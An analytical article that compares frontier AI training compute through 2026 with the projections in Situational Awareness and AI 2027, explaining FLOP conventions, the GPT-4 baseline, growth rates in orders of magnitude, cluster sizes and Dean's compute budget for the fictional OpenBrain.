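# Frontier AI training compute through 2026 compared with the projections in Situational Awareness and AI 2027

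## What training compute measures and how its growth is counted

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic computers do to produce an AI model. For the leading language models, it has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field's inputs. Models trained with more compute have generally performed better, so forecasters often begin by asking how much computing power developers will be able to use.

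Two such forecasts were widely read. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series Situational Awareness in June 2024. The compute behind frontier models had grown at a steady rate for about fifteen years, and in the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he expected that trend to continue, along with improvements in algorithms and in the fixes that turn a chatbot into an agent. If all three trends held, he thought it "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain. Its compute figures come from a supplement, Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025). Through 2026, compute mostly determines the size of OpenBrain's training runs. In 2027 the company uses a growing share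 of its chips for experiments and for running AI models as researchers, and the share used for training drops from 40% to 20%.

Situational Awareness and AI 2027 each make a claim about how compute translates into capability, separate from their compute projections. Developers could have bought as many chips as forecast and still built weaker models than expected, or built stronger models with fewer chips.

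### FLOP, training runs and H100-equivalents

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations per second. They write training totals in scientific notation, where 2e25 means a 2 followed by 25 zeros.

The FLOP count for the same training run can differ by a factor of two depending on the counting convention. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methodology page for its model database, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP and doesn't adjust for numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, performs about 1e15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit ones. Dean therefore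 gives the size of one projected run as 2e28 FLOP, or 4e28 in 8-bit terms.

A training run sets the billions of adjustable numbers inside a model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In the reinforcement-learning stage that follows, human raters judge the model's outputs and an algorithm adjusts it towards the ones they prefer. At the time, this second stage was more of a finishing step. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-4*, attributed the model's capabilities mainly to pre-training and reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback did not improve its exam scores.

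Developers have since extended reinforcement learning to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Dean estimated that post-training, which consists largely of reinforcement learning, already took about 40% of OpenAI's training compute in 2024, and he projected 60% for a leading company in 2026. It therefore matters more than it used to which stages are counted. A broad count of training compute covers both stages of the run that produced the final model. The total in Epoch AI's database covers pre-training, including that of any base model the developers built on, but fine-tuning goes in a separate column when it is clearly a distinct phase, so the total could leave out part of a long reinforcement-learning stage. Neither count includes the experiments and synthetic data that came before the final run, which belong to a developer's wider research compute.

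The compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the time they ran and their utilization, which is the share of peak speed they actually achieved. For example, Dean estimated that the largest pre-training run OpenAI could manage in 2024 would use 100,000 H100s for four months. Together these chips have a peak speed of 1e20 FLOP/s, so in four months, or about ten million seconds, they would perform 1e27 operations at full speed. Real runs typically reach 30 to 50% of peak because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. At 30%, the total is 3e26 FLOP, which is Dean's figure.

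Developers do not all use H100s, so analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides each chip's rated 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. Dean's conversion, which uses processing performance, is equivalent. By this measure, one GB200, a later Nvidia chip, counts as about 2.5 H100e. H100e measures capacity, which must be multiplied by time and utilization to get FLOP. The unit suits training better than answering users' requests, which is often limited by the speed of a chip's memory. Dean switches to a unit based on memory bandwidth when he calculates how many AI researchers OpenBrain could run.

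### Orders of magnitude and compounding

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. The base-10 logarithm of a yearly growth factor gives the growth in OOMs a year, so a tenfold rise is 1 OOM, a hundredfold rise is 2, and a rise of about 3.2 times is half an OOM. OOMs are convenient because combined growth can be found by adding them instead of multiplying growth factors. For example, Dean expects the world's AI chips to grow 2.25 times a year and the leading company's share of them to grow 1.5 times a year. The company's compute would then grow about 3.4 times a year, or 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.53 OOMs.

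| Growth per year | OOMs per year | Doubling time | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 times | 0.35 | 10.3 months | about 26 times |
| 3.2 times | 0.5 | 7.2 months | 100 times |
| 3.4 times | 0.53 | 6.8 months | about 134 times |
| 5 times | 0.7 | 5.2 months | about 630 times |

Aschenbrenner took a growth rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year from the historical record and carried it forward, while Epoch AI measures 0.7 OOM a year for frontier language models since 2020. From the same starting point, compute growing at the faster rate is 1.6 times as high after one year and more than six times as high after four. It grows a hundredfold in a little under three years, compared with four years at the slower rate. Starting from 2e25 FLOP, compute would reach 2e27 FLOP after four years at the slower rate and about 1.3e28 FLOP at the faster rate.

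Aschenbrenner rounds a threefold increase to half an OOM, which is fine for a rough count, but the error adds up over several years. A threefold increase is about 0.48 OOMs, so tripling every year for four years multiplies compute by 81, compared with 100 for half an OOM a year.

### Raw compute and effective compute

All of this concerns raw compute, the number of operations used in training. Forecasters also use effective compute, which is easy to confuse with raw compute because both are measured in FLOP. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency. If a new training method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the operations, a run of 1e26 FLOP with that method is equivalent to a run of 1e27 FLOP with the old one.

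Aschenbrenner's best-known forecast is that effective compute would rise about 100,000-fold, or 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), in the four years after GPT-4. He thought raw compute was very likely to grow by 2 OOMs by the end of 2027, and that 3 was plausible. He expected most of the rest to come from better algorithms. Comparing the 100,000-fold figure with growth in FLOP alone would make his forecast look far too high, even if raw compute had grown as he expected.

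Only raw compute can be compared directly with a FLOP count. Developers record how many chips they used, how long the chips ran and what speed they achieved, and publishing those records would settle the figure. Outsiders usually have to estimate these quantities, sometimes badly. Developers have no such record of effective compute. Researchers have to infer it by comparing how well different models perform and working out how much more computation an older method would have needed. These estimates are imprecise. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over four years, the central estimate gives a 64-fold gain, while a 14-month halving time gives about 11-fold and a 5-month halving time gives nearly 800-fold.

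It may be wrong to look for a single multiplier for algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calls compute growth relatively straightforward to measure and says that the field still lacks a clear accounting of algorithmic progress. It traces most of the progress it examines to one change, the move from LSTMs (an older network design that reads text in sequence) to the Transformer, which nearly all large language models now use. The benefit of that change depends on scale, so an efficiency gain measured on small models can be a poor guide to the gain at the frontier, where both forecasts apply it.

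### The GPT-4 baseline

Both forecasts measure progress from GPT-4, the OpenAI model that led the field in 2023. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training compute, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1e25 FLOP, based on reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. Most comparisons round this to 2e25.

The widely repeated figure for GPT-4's training compute is uncertain. Epoch AI's methodology page gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, a category whose 90% interval extends to a factor of about 31 in either direction. Aschenbrenner quoted a narrower range, 8e24 to 4e25 FLOP, which still spans a factor of five. An error in the GPT-4 figure affects his projection more than Dean's. Aschenbrenner multiplies up from GPT-4, so a baseline that is half the true figure halves every later point. Dean estimates training runs from chip counts and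 uses GPT-4 only for comparison, as when he describes a run of 2e28 FLOP as about 1,000 times larger.

GPT-4 also has two dates. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and, according to the survey *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023), released it on March 14, 2023. The company spent much of the intervening seven months testing the model and adjusting its behaviour. Growth rates calculated from GPT-4 depend on which date is used. Suppose a developer finished a run of 2e27 FLOP, a hundred times GPT-4, in December 2026 and released the model at once. Counted from March 2023, compute would have grown 2 OOMs in three and three-quarter years, or 0.53 OOMs a year, slightly faster than Aschenbrenner's trend. Counted from August 2022, it would have grown 0.46 OOMs a year, slower than the trend.

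Growth can reasonably be measured using either the date a model finished training or the date it was released. The end of training is closer to when the developer used the compute, but companies seldom announce it. Release dates are public for nearly every model, but they include the time the company spent on testing. Measuring from the end of GPT-4's training to a later model's release adds a testing period to one end only, which makes growth look slower than it was. The choice matters just as much for projections. At half an OOM a year, a projection that starts from GPT-4's compute in August 2022, when it finished training, is about twice as high at every later date as one that starts in March 2023, when it was released.

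### Four quantities that share a vocabulary

News reports about AI and computing power switch freely between the largest training run, the largest data center, a single company's compute and the world's stock of chips. Each grows at its own rate, so a projection for one is, by itself, weak evidence about the others.

The size of a training run is the total computation it uses, measured in FLOP. Outsiders can identify only the largest known run, the one with the highest published estimate, because a developer may have trained a larger model privately. For example, Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 used 4.6e26 FLOP, or about 22 times as much as GPT-4.

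The largest known data center is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and has an estimated capacity of 1.5 million H100e. If SpaceXAI devoted the entire site to one run for 100 days at 40% utilization, the run would use about 5e27 FLOP. That is an upper limit, and the company may well divide the site among many jobs.

A company's total compute includes all the chips it owns or rents, across every site. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, nearly all in other companies' data centers. OpenAI uses these chips to answer users' requests and run experiments as well as to train models.

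The world's stock of AI chips includes everyone's chips, even those used to recommend videos or place advertisements. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch AI put its cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100e. Growth in this stock is different from growth in sales of new chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, while the stock roughly tripled during 2025, according to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*.

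The largest training run can grow faster than the world's stock of chips for a while, if developers use a larger share of those chips or train for longer. It can also grow more slowly. Dean estimated that OpenAI had about 2.5e27 FLOP available in 2024, and that its largest feasible pre-training run would have used about an eighth of that. A company in that position could triple its chips without increasing its largest run, if it used the new ones for research and for serving customers.

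## The compute path projected in Situational Awareness

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts its compute estimates with three OpenAI models, using figures from Epoch AI's database. It puts GPT-2 (2019) at about 4e21 FLOP, GPT-3 (2020) at about 3e23 and GPT-4 (2023) at 8e24 to 4e25. By these estimates, raw compute grew by about 2 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and by another 1.5 to 2 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The essay puts the total increase over the four years at 3,000 to 10,000 times.

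That is 0.9 to 1 OOM a year, about twice the rate projected in Situational Awareness. The paper doesn't extend the faster rate because it treats the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as a one-off, when enough hardware already existed for OpenAI to go from a fairly small experiment to filling a whole data center. GPT-4 needed a new and much larger cluster, and each later model would too. On this view, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is the better guide. The two releases were nearly three years apart, so the paper's estimates give 0.5 to 0.75 OOMs a year.

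Aschenbrenner based the half-OOM yearly rate on an Epoch AI chart of notable models, which he read as showing roughly that growth in frontier training compute for a decade and a half. He attributed the growth mainly to rising investment, helped by chips specialised for AI. For comparison, he put Moore's law at 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade in its best years. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending, but gives a faster rate of 4.4 times a year.

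### Epoch AI's faster rate

A higher estimate of compute growth was also available by May 2024, a month before *Situational Awareness* came out. *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla, 2024) updated Epoch AI's trend estimates with three times as much data as before, and its growth rate is equivalent to 0.6 to 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. Epoch AI fitted the trend several ways and showed that the result depends on which models are in the sample and when the trend starts.

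| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 0.61 |
| Ten largest at time of release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 0.72 |
| Ten largest, without the AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times | 0.62 |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3 times | 0.52 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times | 0.70 |
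| Large-scale models, older definition | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7 times | 0.57 |
| Large-scale models, older definition and data | 2016 to 2022 | 2.3 times | 0.36 |

Two rows are close to or below half an OOM. One includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing programs, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Their training compute was so large for its time that including them makes later growth look slow. The other row is an older result from a smaller dataset. Epoch AI recommended using growth of 4 to 5 times a year as a summary of the trend and a baseline for forecasts.

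Growth of half an OOM a year also fits the recent past poorly. Epoch AI tested its own rates by projecting forward from GPT-3 to GPT-4's release date. Growth of 4 times a year gave 1e25 FLOP and 5 times a year gave 3e25, compared with Epoch's estimate of 2e25 for GPT-4. The same calculation at half an OOM a year gives about 7.5e24, which is too low by a factor of nearly three and just below the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range for GPT-4.

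Situational Awareness does not explain why it uses the lower rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, but rounding is the most likely reason. It counts in half-OOM steps, so growth of 4 or 5 times a year rounds to 0.5 OOMs. It also uses 0.5 OOMs for yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency. At 4 times a year, compute would grow 256 times in four years, compared with 100 times at the lower rate.

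The lower rate fits the growth of training clusters better than that of training runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* later estimated that frontier training compute had grown 4.8 times a year since 2020, and found that training runs had also become about 1.4 times longer each year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives growth of about 3.4 times a year, or 0.53 OOMs, in the computing speed used for a run. Aschenbrenner described his figure as growth in training compute, so the match is probably a coincidence, but his main projection was of clusters.

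### The training clusters, 2022 to 2030

The *Situational Awareness* chapter "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster" contains Aschenbrenner's calculations of what the trend would mean for the largest training clusters if it lasted until 2030. He described the results as back-of-the-envelope numbers.

| Year | Compared with GPT-4's cluster | H100e | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | same | about 10,000 | about $500 million | about 10 MW |
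| 2024 | +1 OOM | about 100,000 | billions of dollars | about 100 MW |
| 2026 | +2 OOMs | about 1 million | tens of billions | about 1 GW |
| 2028 | +3 OOMs | about 10 million | hundreds of billions | about 10 GW |
| 2030 | +4 OOMs | about 100 million | over $1 trillion | about 100 GW |

The 2022 row describes the cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-4. Outside analysts believed it had about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. Aschenbrenner took an H100 to be two to three times as fast as an A100, which gives roughly 10,000 H100e. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and the later dates are counted from then, so each row refers to about August of its year.

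The 2026 cluster would draw as much power as the Hoover Dam or a large nuclear reactor produces. Aschenbrenner had heard rumours of a cluster in Kuwait of about that size, with 1.4 million H100e and 1 GW of power. For 2028 he cited media reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion cluster. Running a 10 GW cluster for a year would take 87.6 TWh of electricity, slightly less than Washington state uses. The 2030 cluster would need more than a fifth of US electricity production. He thought a cluster of about $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI, and that developers might use the trillion-dollar cluster to train and run superintelligence.

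The power column assumes 1 kW per H100e in every row. An H100 draws 700 watts, and Aschenbrenner cited an estimate of about 1,400 watts including cooling, networking and storage. He chose a lower figure because he expected some improvement in efficiency. A cluster of 100,000 actual H100s would therefore need about 140 MW, while the table lists 100 MW. In later rows, the table could instead overstate power, because newer chips do more work per watt.

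The cost column covers building the whole cluster. People often quote $100 million for training GPT-4, which is roughly the cost of renting the chips during the run. Aschenbrenner considered this figure misleading because nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months. He estimated the cost of the GPT-4 cluster at $500 million in two ways. First, he priced 25,000 A100s at a dollar an hour each for two to three years. Second, he priced 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each and doubled the total, since Nvidia's chips make up about half the cost of a cluster.

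For later rows, Aschenbrenner assumed that each dollar would buy about 35% more computing power every year. At that rate, a dollar would buy about 11 times as much after eight years, so 10,000 times the compute would cost around $450 billion rather than $1 trillion. The $1 trillion figure implies an improvement of about 22% a year. He allowed for an error of this size, noting that a trillion dollars might buy closer to 4.5 orders of magnitude than 4.

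For Aschenbrenner's cluster cost to rise from $500 million to $1 trillion in eight years, spending must grow 2.6 times a year, which is close to the historical rate. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The paper measured amortized cost, which counts the cost of hardware only for the part of its life that a run uses, so its dollar amounts are not comparable with Aschenbrenner's. The growth rates are comparable if runs continue to use a similar part of that life.

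Aschenbrenner expected total investment in AI computing to double each year while the largest cluster tripled, so a few leading companies would have to take a growing share of the world's chips. He estimated that the largest cluster in 2024 had 100,000 H100e, or 1 to 2% of the 5 to 10 million shipped worldwide. For 2028, he projected a cluster of 10 million H100e, or 10% of about 100 million shipped. He thought power would limit this expansion before chips did, because arranging new power supplies and sites takes longer than ordering chips.

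### Two dates for a hundredfold increase

In the table, the largest cluster reaches 100 times the size of GPT-4's around August 2026. In the opening chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote that the same increase was very likely by the end of 2027, sixteen months later, and that a 1,000-fold increase was plausible by then. The mismatch is odd because he presented this forecast as a conclusion from the cluster chapter.

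In the chapter on automating AI research, Aschenbrenner expected training clusters in 2027 to be approaching 3 OOMs larger, with more than 10 million A100-equivalents. Ten million is 400 times GPT-4's 25,000, or 2.6 OOMs. The trend in the table reaches 2.7 OOMs at the end of 2027, so these two chapters nearly agree, while the opening chapter's projection is lower.

Part of the gap comes from the starting date. The opening chapter covers the four years after GPT-4, from 2023 to 2027, which at half an OOM a year gives 2 OOMs. The cluster chapter starts in August 2022 and covers more than five years. The rest of the gap probably reflects a difference in confidence, since "very likely" describes an outcome Aschenbrenner would have been surprised to miss, while the table only extends a trend.

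The gap is large enough to change a verdict on the forecast. Growth of 2 OOMs between August 2022 and the end of 2027 is only 2.4 times a year, well below the historical trend, while 3 OOMs is 3.7 times a year. By October 2026 the table's date for a hundredfold increase had passed, but the opening chapter's deadline was still more than a year away. A run that missed the table's date could therefore still meet the most confident claim in Situational Awareness.

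His forecast of AI capability depends more on the higher figure. He expected 5 OOMs of effective compute, about 2 of them from better algorithms. That leaves 3 for raw compute, the amount he called only plausible. He also expected further gains from "unhobbling", his name for changes such as tools and step-by-step reasoning that let a model use abilities it already has, but he didn't try to measure them on the same scale.

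### From clusters to FLOP

Aschenbrenner projected the size of clusters but gave no FLOP figures for future training runs. Converting cluster size to FLOP requires assuming that runs keep about the same length and utilization as GPT-4's. He supposed, for illustration, that GPT-4's training took three months. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s would perform about 7.8e25 operations in that time, so GPT-4's estimated 2e25 FLOP implies utilization of about 26%. That is a little below the usual range but close enough to suggest that the chip count and the FLOP estimate describe the same run.

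If run length and utilization stay the same, training compute grows in proportion to cluster size. The table below starts from 2e25 FLOP and counts from each of GPT-4's two dates.

| Date | From end of training, August 2022 | From release, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 2e26 FLOP | 1e26 FLOP |
| December 2025 | 9e26 | 5e26 |
| August 2026 | 2e27 | 1e27 |
| December 2026 | 3e27 | 1.5e27 |
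| December 2027 | 9e27 | 5e27 |
| August 2028 | 2e28 | 1e28 |

The main projection, in the middle column, uses Aschenbrenner's own dates and gives 2e26 FLOP in mid-2024, 2e27 in mid-2026 and 2e28 in mid-2028. It starts from his estimate of GPT-4's training compute, which is a range, so the mid-2026 figure could be anywhere from 8e26 to 4e27 FLOP.

Longer runs would raise these figures. If run length had grown by a factor of 1.4 each year from three months in 2022, runs would last nearly a year by August 2026, and the million-chip cluster would produce almost 8e27 FLOP instead of 2e27. Epoch AI considers runs much longer than a year unlikely under current conditions, so this growth would probably soon stop. Developers also have good reason to keep runs shorter, because a model that takes a year to train uses year-old methods when it comes out.

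### What the projection leaves open

Aschenbrenner didn't say whether reinforcement learning counts towards the compute trend. His chart of past and future growth covered only base models, the product of pre-training. He put reinforcement learning from human feedback under unhobbling, and noted that such techniques often need only a fraction of the compute used in pre-training. That was a fair description in June 2024, but it would no longer be accurate if reinforcement learning took up most of a run's compute, as Dean projected for 2026. If post-training used 60% of the compute in a 2e27 FLOP run, the total would match Aschenbrenner's path, but pre-training would use only 8e26 FLOP, 40% of the projected amount. The total is the fairer comparison for a claim about raw compute, but it includes some of what he had classed as unhobbling.

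Aschenbrenner counted the full cost of construction partly because developers also need their clusters for preliminary experiments, failed runs and other models. But he didn't say how much of a cluster the flagship run would occupy, or for how long. The FLOP figures above assume that the run uses the whole cluster, as GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP run seems to have used all of its 10,000 H100e. If the flagship run had only half the chips, a developer could build the projected cluster on schedule and train a model with half the projected compute.

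Each row's date is also ambiguous. If the dates are counted from the end of GPT-4's training, a run on the 2026 cluster would finish around August 2026, so the cluster would have to be working by the spring. Elsewhere Aschenbrenner wrote as though the date were when the cluster would exist. On that reading, the first full run would end some months later, and the model would come out later still. If compute grows by half an OOM a year, a six-month delay lowers the compute expected at a given date by a factor of 1.8.

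Aschenbrenner also called it a key uncertainty whether a training run could be distributed across sites, since using 100 locations would make it much easier to find the power. Developers have since trained models across several clusters, and Epoch AI lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as examples. A company could therefore reach the projected run size without building the single site in the table, so the size of its largest data center would understate what it could train.

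## The compute path projected in AI 2027

Aschenbrenner started at GPT-4 and extended a line. Dean started from the supply of chips. He estimated how many AI chips the world would have, what share of them the leading company would use, how much of that share would go to training, and how long each training run would last. Multiplying these by a chip's speed and by utilization gives the size of a run:

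training compute = world stock × company's share × training share × speed per chip × time × utilization

A projection built by multiplying several inputs is easier to challenge than a trend line, because a sceptic can point to the input that looks wrong. But errors in the inputs also multiply, so if three of them are each 25% too high, the projected training run will be almost twice as large as it should be.

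### The world's chips and the leading company's share

Dean put the world's stock of AI chips at 10 million H100e in March 2025 and expected it to reach 100 million by December 2027, growth of about 2.25 times a year. He projected 18 million at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026. He attributed the growth to chips becoming 1.35 times faster per square millimetre each year and factories producing 1.65 times as much chip area each year.

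The 1.35 figure is Epoch AI's historical trend, which Dean compared with Nvidia's plans. He expected Rubin, the Nvidia generation due around 2027, to be six times as fast as the H100 on 16-bit numbers, with about 2.4 times the chip area. Rubin would therefore be only 2.5 times as fast per unit of area after three years, a gain of about 1.35 times a year.

Dean based his estimate that AI chip production would grow by a factor of 1.65 a year on likely limits in the supply chain. AI chips used at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, so he saw plenty of room to expand there. The main constraints were advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the fast memory itself. Suppliers of both were planning to grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Dean thought they would beat those plans and double their raw capacity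 annually, but he divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. After 2027, he expected AI to run out of spare production lines and growth in chip production to fall to a factor of about 1.25 a year. The fast growth in AI 2027 therefore comes partly from using spare capacity in existing factories.

Hardly any of this compute projection relies on the scenario's account of AI speeding up research. Dean raised the efficiency of the average 2027 chip from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's, assuming AI systems would by then help design specialised chips, but that adds only about 5 million H100e to a stock of 100 million.

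He modeled OpenBrain's share on OpenAI's. From reports of OpenAI's computing costs, he inferred that it rented about 250,000 H100s on average in 2024 and 460,000 by the end of the year, around 5% of the world's stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives a year-end estimate of 386,000 H100e, which is 16% lower. That is close for estimates of this kind, so the starting point looks sound.

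Projecting the share forward relies more on judgement. Dean expected OpenAI to use 20% of the world's AI chips by the end of 2027, as Microsoft built capacity for it and smaller users lost share. He expected its rivals to use a larger share too. Google, for example, would devote 90% of its chips to building general AI, up from about 30%, leaving far fewer for systems such as video recommendation. The share can't grow 1.5 times a year for long, because a company with 20% of the world's chips would need all of them four years later.

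Dean is not quite consistent about this rate. His figure of 3.4 times a year for the company's total compute assumes that its share grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, but when he introduces the training runs, he uses 1.4. Total compute would then grow 3.15 times a year, almost exactly Aschenbrenner's half an OOM.

### The Agent runs

OpenBrain's models are called Agent-0 to Agent-4. The table gives Dean's inputs and his figure for each run. The last column is a recalculation from the same inputs, at 1e15 FLOP/s per H100e and 30% utilization, counting the first and last months of each period in full.

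| Model | Training period | World stock (H100e) | Company's share | Used for training | Dean's figure (FLOP) | Recalculated (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 to May 2025 | 10M | 6% | 40% | 1e27 | 1.5e27 |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 to Feb 2026 | 18M | 9% | 40% | 4e27 | 4.1e27 |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 to Mar 2027 | 38M | 14% | 36% | 2e28 | 1.8e28 |
| Agent-3 | Mar 2027 to Aug 2027 | 60M | 16% | 24% | +1e28 | +1.1e28 |
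| Agent-4 | Aug 2027 to Dec 2027 | 80M | 18% | 20% | +1e28 | +1.1e28 |

For Agent-1, 9% of 18 million H100e is 1.62 million, and 40% of that gives about 650,000 chips for training. At 1e15 operations a second each, they have a combined peak speed of 6.5e20 FLOP/s. Over eight months, or about 21 million seconds, they would perform 1.4e28 operations at full speed and 4.1e27 at 30% utilization.

The plus signs for Agent-3 and Agent-4 mean that OpenBrain adds this compute to a model it already has. Dean expected no large pre-training runs in 2027. OpenBrain would spend the year on further reinforcement learning for the large model it had pre-trained in 2026. This would bring the total to about 3e28 by August and 4e28 by December.

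The recalculation matches Dean's figures to within rounding for every model except Agent-0, where the inputs give 1.5e27 and he wrote 1e27. He doesn't explain the gap. One likely reason is that the chip count is too high for the period. Six percent of 10 million is 600,000 H100e, but Dean thought OpenAI had only 460,000 at the end of 2024, three months into the run. Using 460,000 gives 1.2e27, which rounds to his figure. Alternatively, he may have taken the number from his annual budget for OpenAI, which was 2.5e27 FLOP for 2024, since 40% of that is 1e27. Higher utilization would widen the gap. Dean's charts of total compute assume 40% rather than 30%, which would raise Agent-0 to 2e27.

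A 1.5-fold gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. It matters mainly because any growth rate calculated from the table starts from Agent-0.

A bigger question is whether one model would get all of a company's training compute, as the formula assumes by giving Agent-0 the whole 40%. Dean's account of OpenAI's 2024 compute fits both a pre-training run of 3e26 FLOP and reinforcement learning on 100,000 H100s for two and a half months into the same 40%. Together they use only a little over half of the chip time he allotted to training that year and total less than 5e26 FLOP, under half of Agent-0's compute. He thought OpenAI couldn't have trained anything much larger, because its chips were spread across at least three suppliers and were probably not well enough connected.

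By 2026 OpenBrain would have to keep 1.9 million H100e working on one model for a year. In AI 2027, it does this with a network of data center campuses that works almost like a single site, joined by fibre cables worth billions of dollars. If linking the campuses proved harder than expected, or if a developer preferred to train several models, its total compute could follow Dean's path exactly while its largest run fell well short of the projection.

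In AI 2027, OpenBrain's new data centers also make a training run of 1e28 FLOP possible in late 2025. This figure describes the capacity of the data centers, not the compute used to train Agent-1. The scenario gives the network 2.5 million H100e, which would perform just under 1e28 operations if all of them worked on one model for 150 days at 30% utilization. Agent-1 is trained on about a quarter as many chips for a longer time, for a total of 4e27 FLOP.

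### Why the runs grow faster than the company

In Dean's projection, OpenBrain's training runs grow faster than its total compute, which rises 0.53 OOMs a year. Run size grows 0.7 OOMs a year, or about fivefold, based on a 20-fold increase in the 22 months between Agent-0, which finishes in May 2025, and Agent-2, which finishes in March 2027.

Part of the difference comes from Agent-0's low figure. In the recalculated column, compute grows 12-fold over the same 22 months, or 0.59 OOMs a year. Most of the remaining difference comes from run length. The number of chips increases eightfold, and the run lasts twelve months instead of eight, which multiplies its compute by another 1.5. Dean gives the training periods without deriving them, so this extra growth depends more on an assumed schedule than on a forecast of chip supply. It's also a one-off, since runs can't keep getting longer without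 delaying the model.

In Dean's year-by-year budget, the leading company uses an average of 250,000 H100e in 2024, 1 million in 2025 and 4 million in 2026. Its compute quadruples in both 2025 and 2026, then grows by a factor of about 2.7 in 2027. The rate of 3.4 times a year is an average over the whole period, so it understates growth in the early years, which are the ones readers can check by late 2026.

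The next table sets the runs beside the half-OOM path, counted from August 2022.

| Date | AI 2027, total for the latest model | Half an OOM a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1e27 FLOP | 5e26 FLOP | 2 |
| February 2026 | 4e27 | 1.1e27 | 3.6 |
| March 2027 | 2e28 | 4e27 | 5 |
| December 2027 | 4e28 | 9e27 | 4 |

AI 2027 projects larger single training runs than the half-OOM path. It has a model with a thousand times GPT-4's training compute in March 2027, a level the half-OOM path reaches in August 2028. The gap starts to close during 2027, because OpenBrain moves its chips to research and its total training compute only doubles in nine months, or 0.4 OOMs a year.

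The compute growth projected in AI 2027 is close to the historical trend. Reaching 2e28 FLOP by March 2027 requires growth of 0.65 OOMs a year from August 2022, slightly less than the 0.7 OOMs a year that Epoch AI measured for frontier language models. Dean's projected runs look steep mostly because Aschenbrenner's growth rate was low.

Counting only pre-training, as Aschenbrenner's chart does, changes the comparison a little. Applying Dean's yearly shares to the months of each run gives roughly 5e26 FLOP of pre-training for Agent-0, 2e27 for Agent-1 and 6e27 for Agent-2. These figures are about level with the half-OOM path at first and about 1.5 times the path by March 2027, so most of the gap between the two forecasts comes from reinforcement learning.

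In October 2026, Agent-2 would be only about halfway through its training period, so the largest finished run on Dean's path would still be Agent-1, at 4e27. It helps to test the company's total compute and its largest run separately. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) judged compute growth to be mostly on pace, with the largest run as a possible exception.

### How OpenBrain was to divide its compute

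The training share is one row of a wider budget that Dean drew up for each year to 2026 and each quarter of 2027. The table omits the second and third quarters of 2027.

| Share of the company's compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
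| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving users | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

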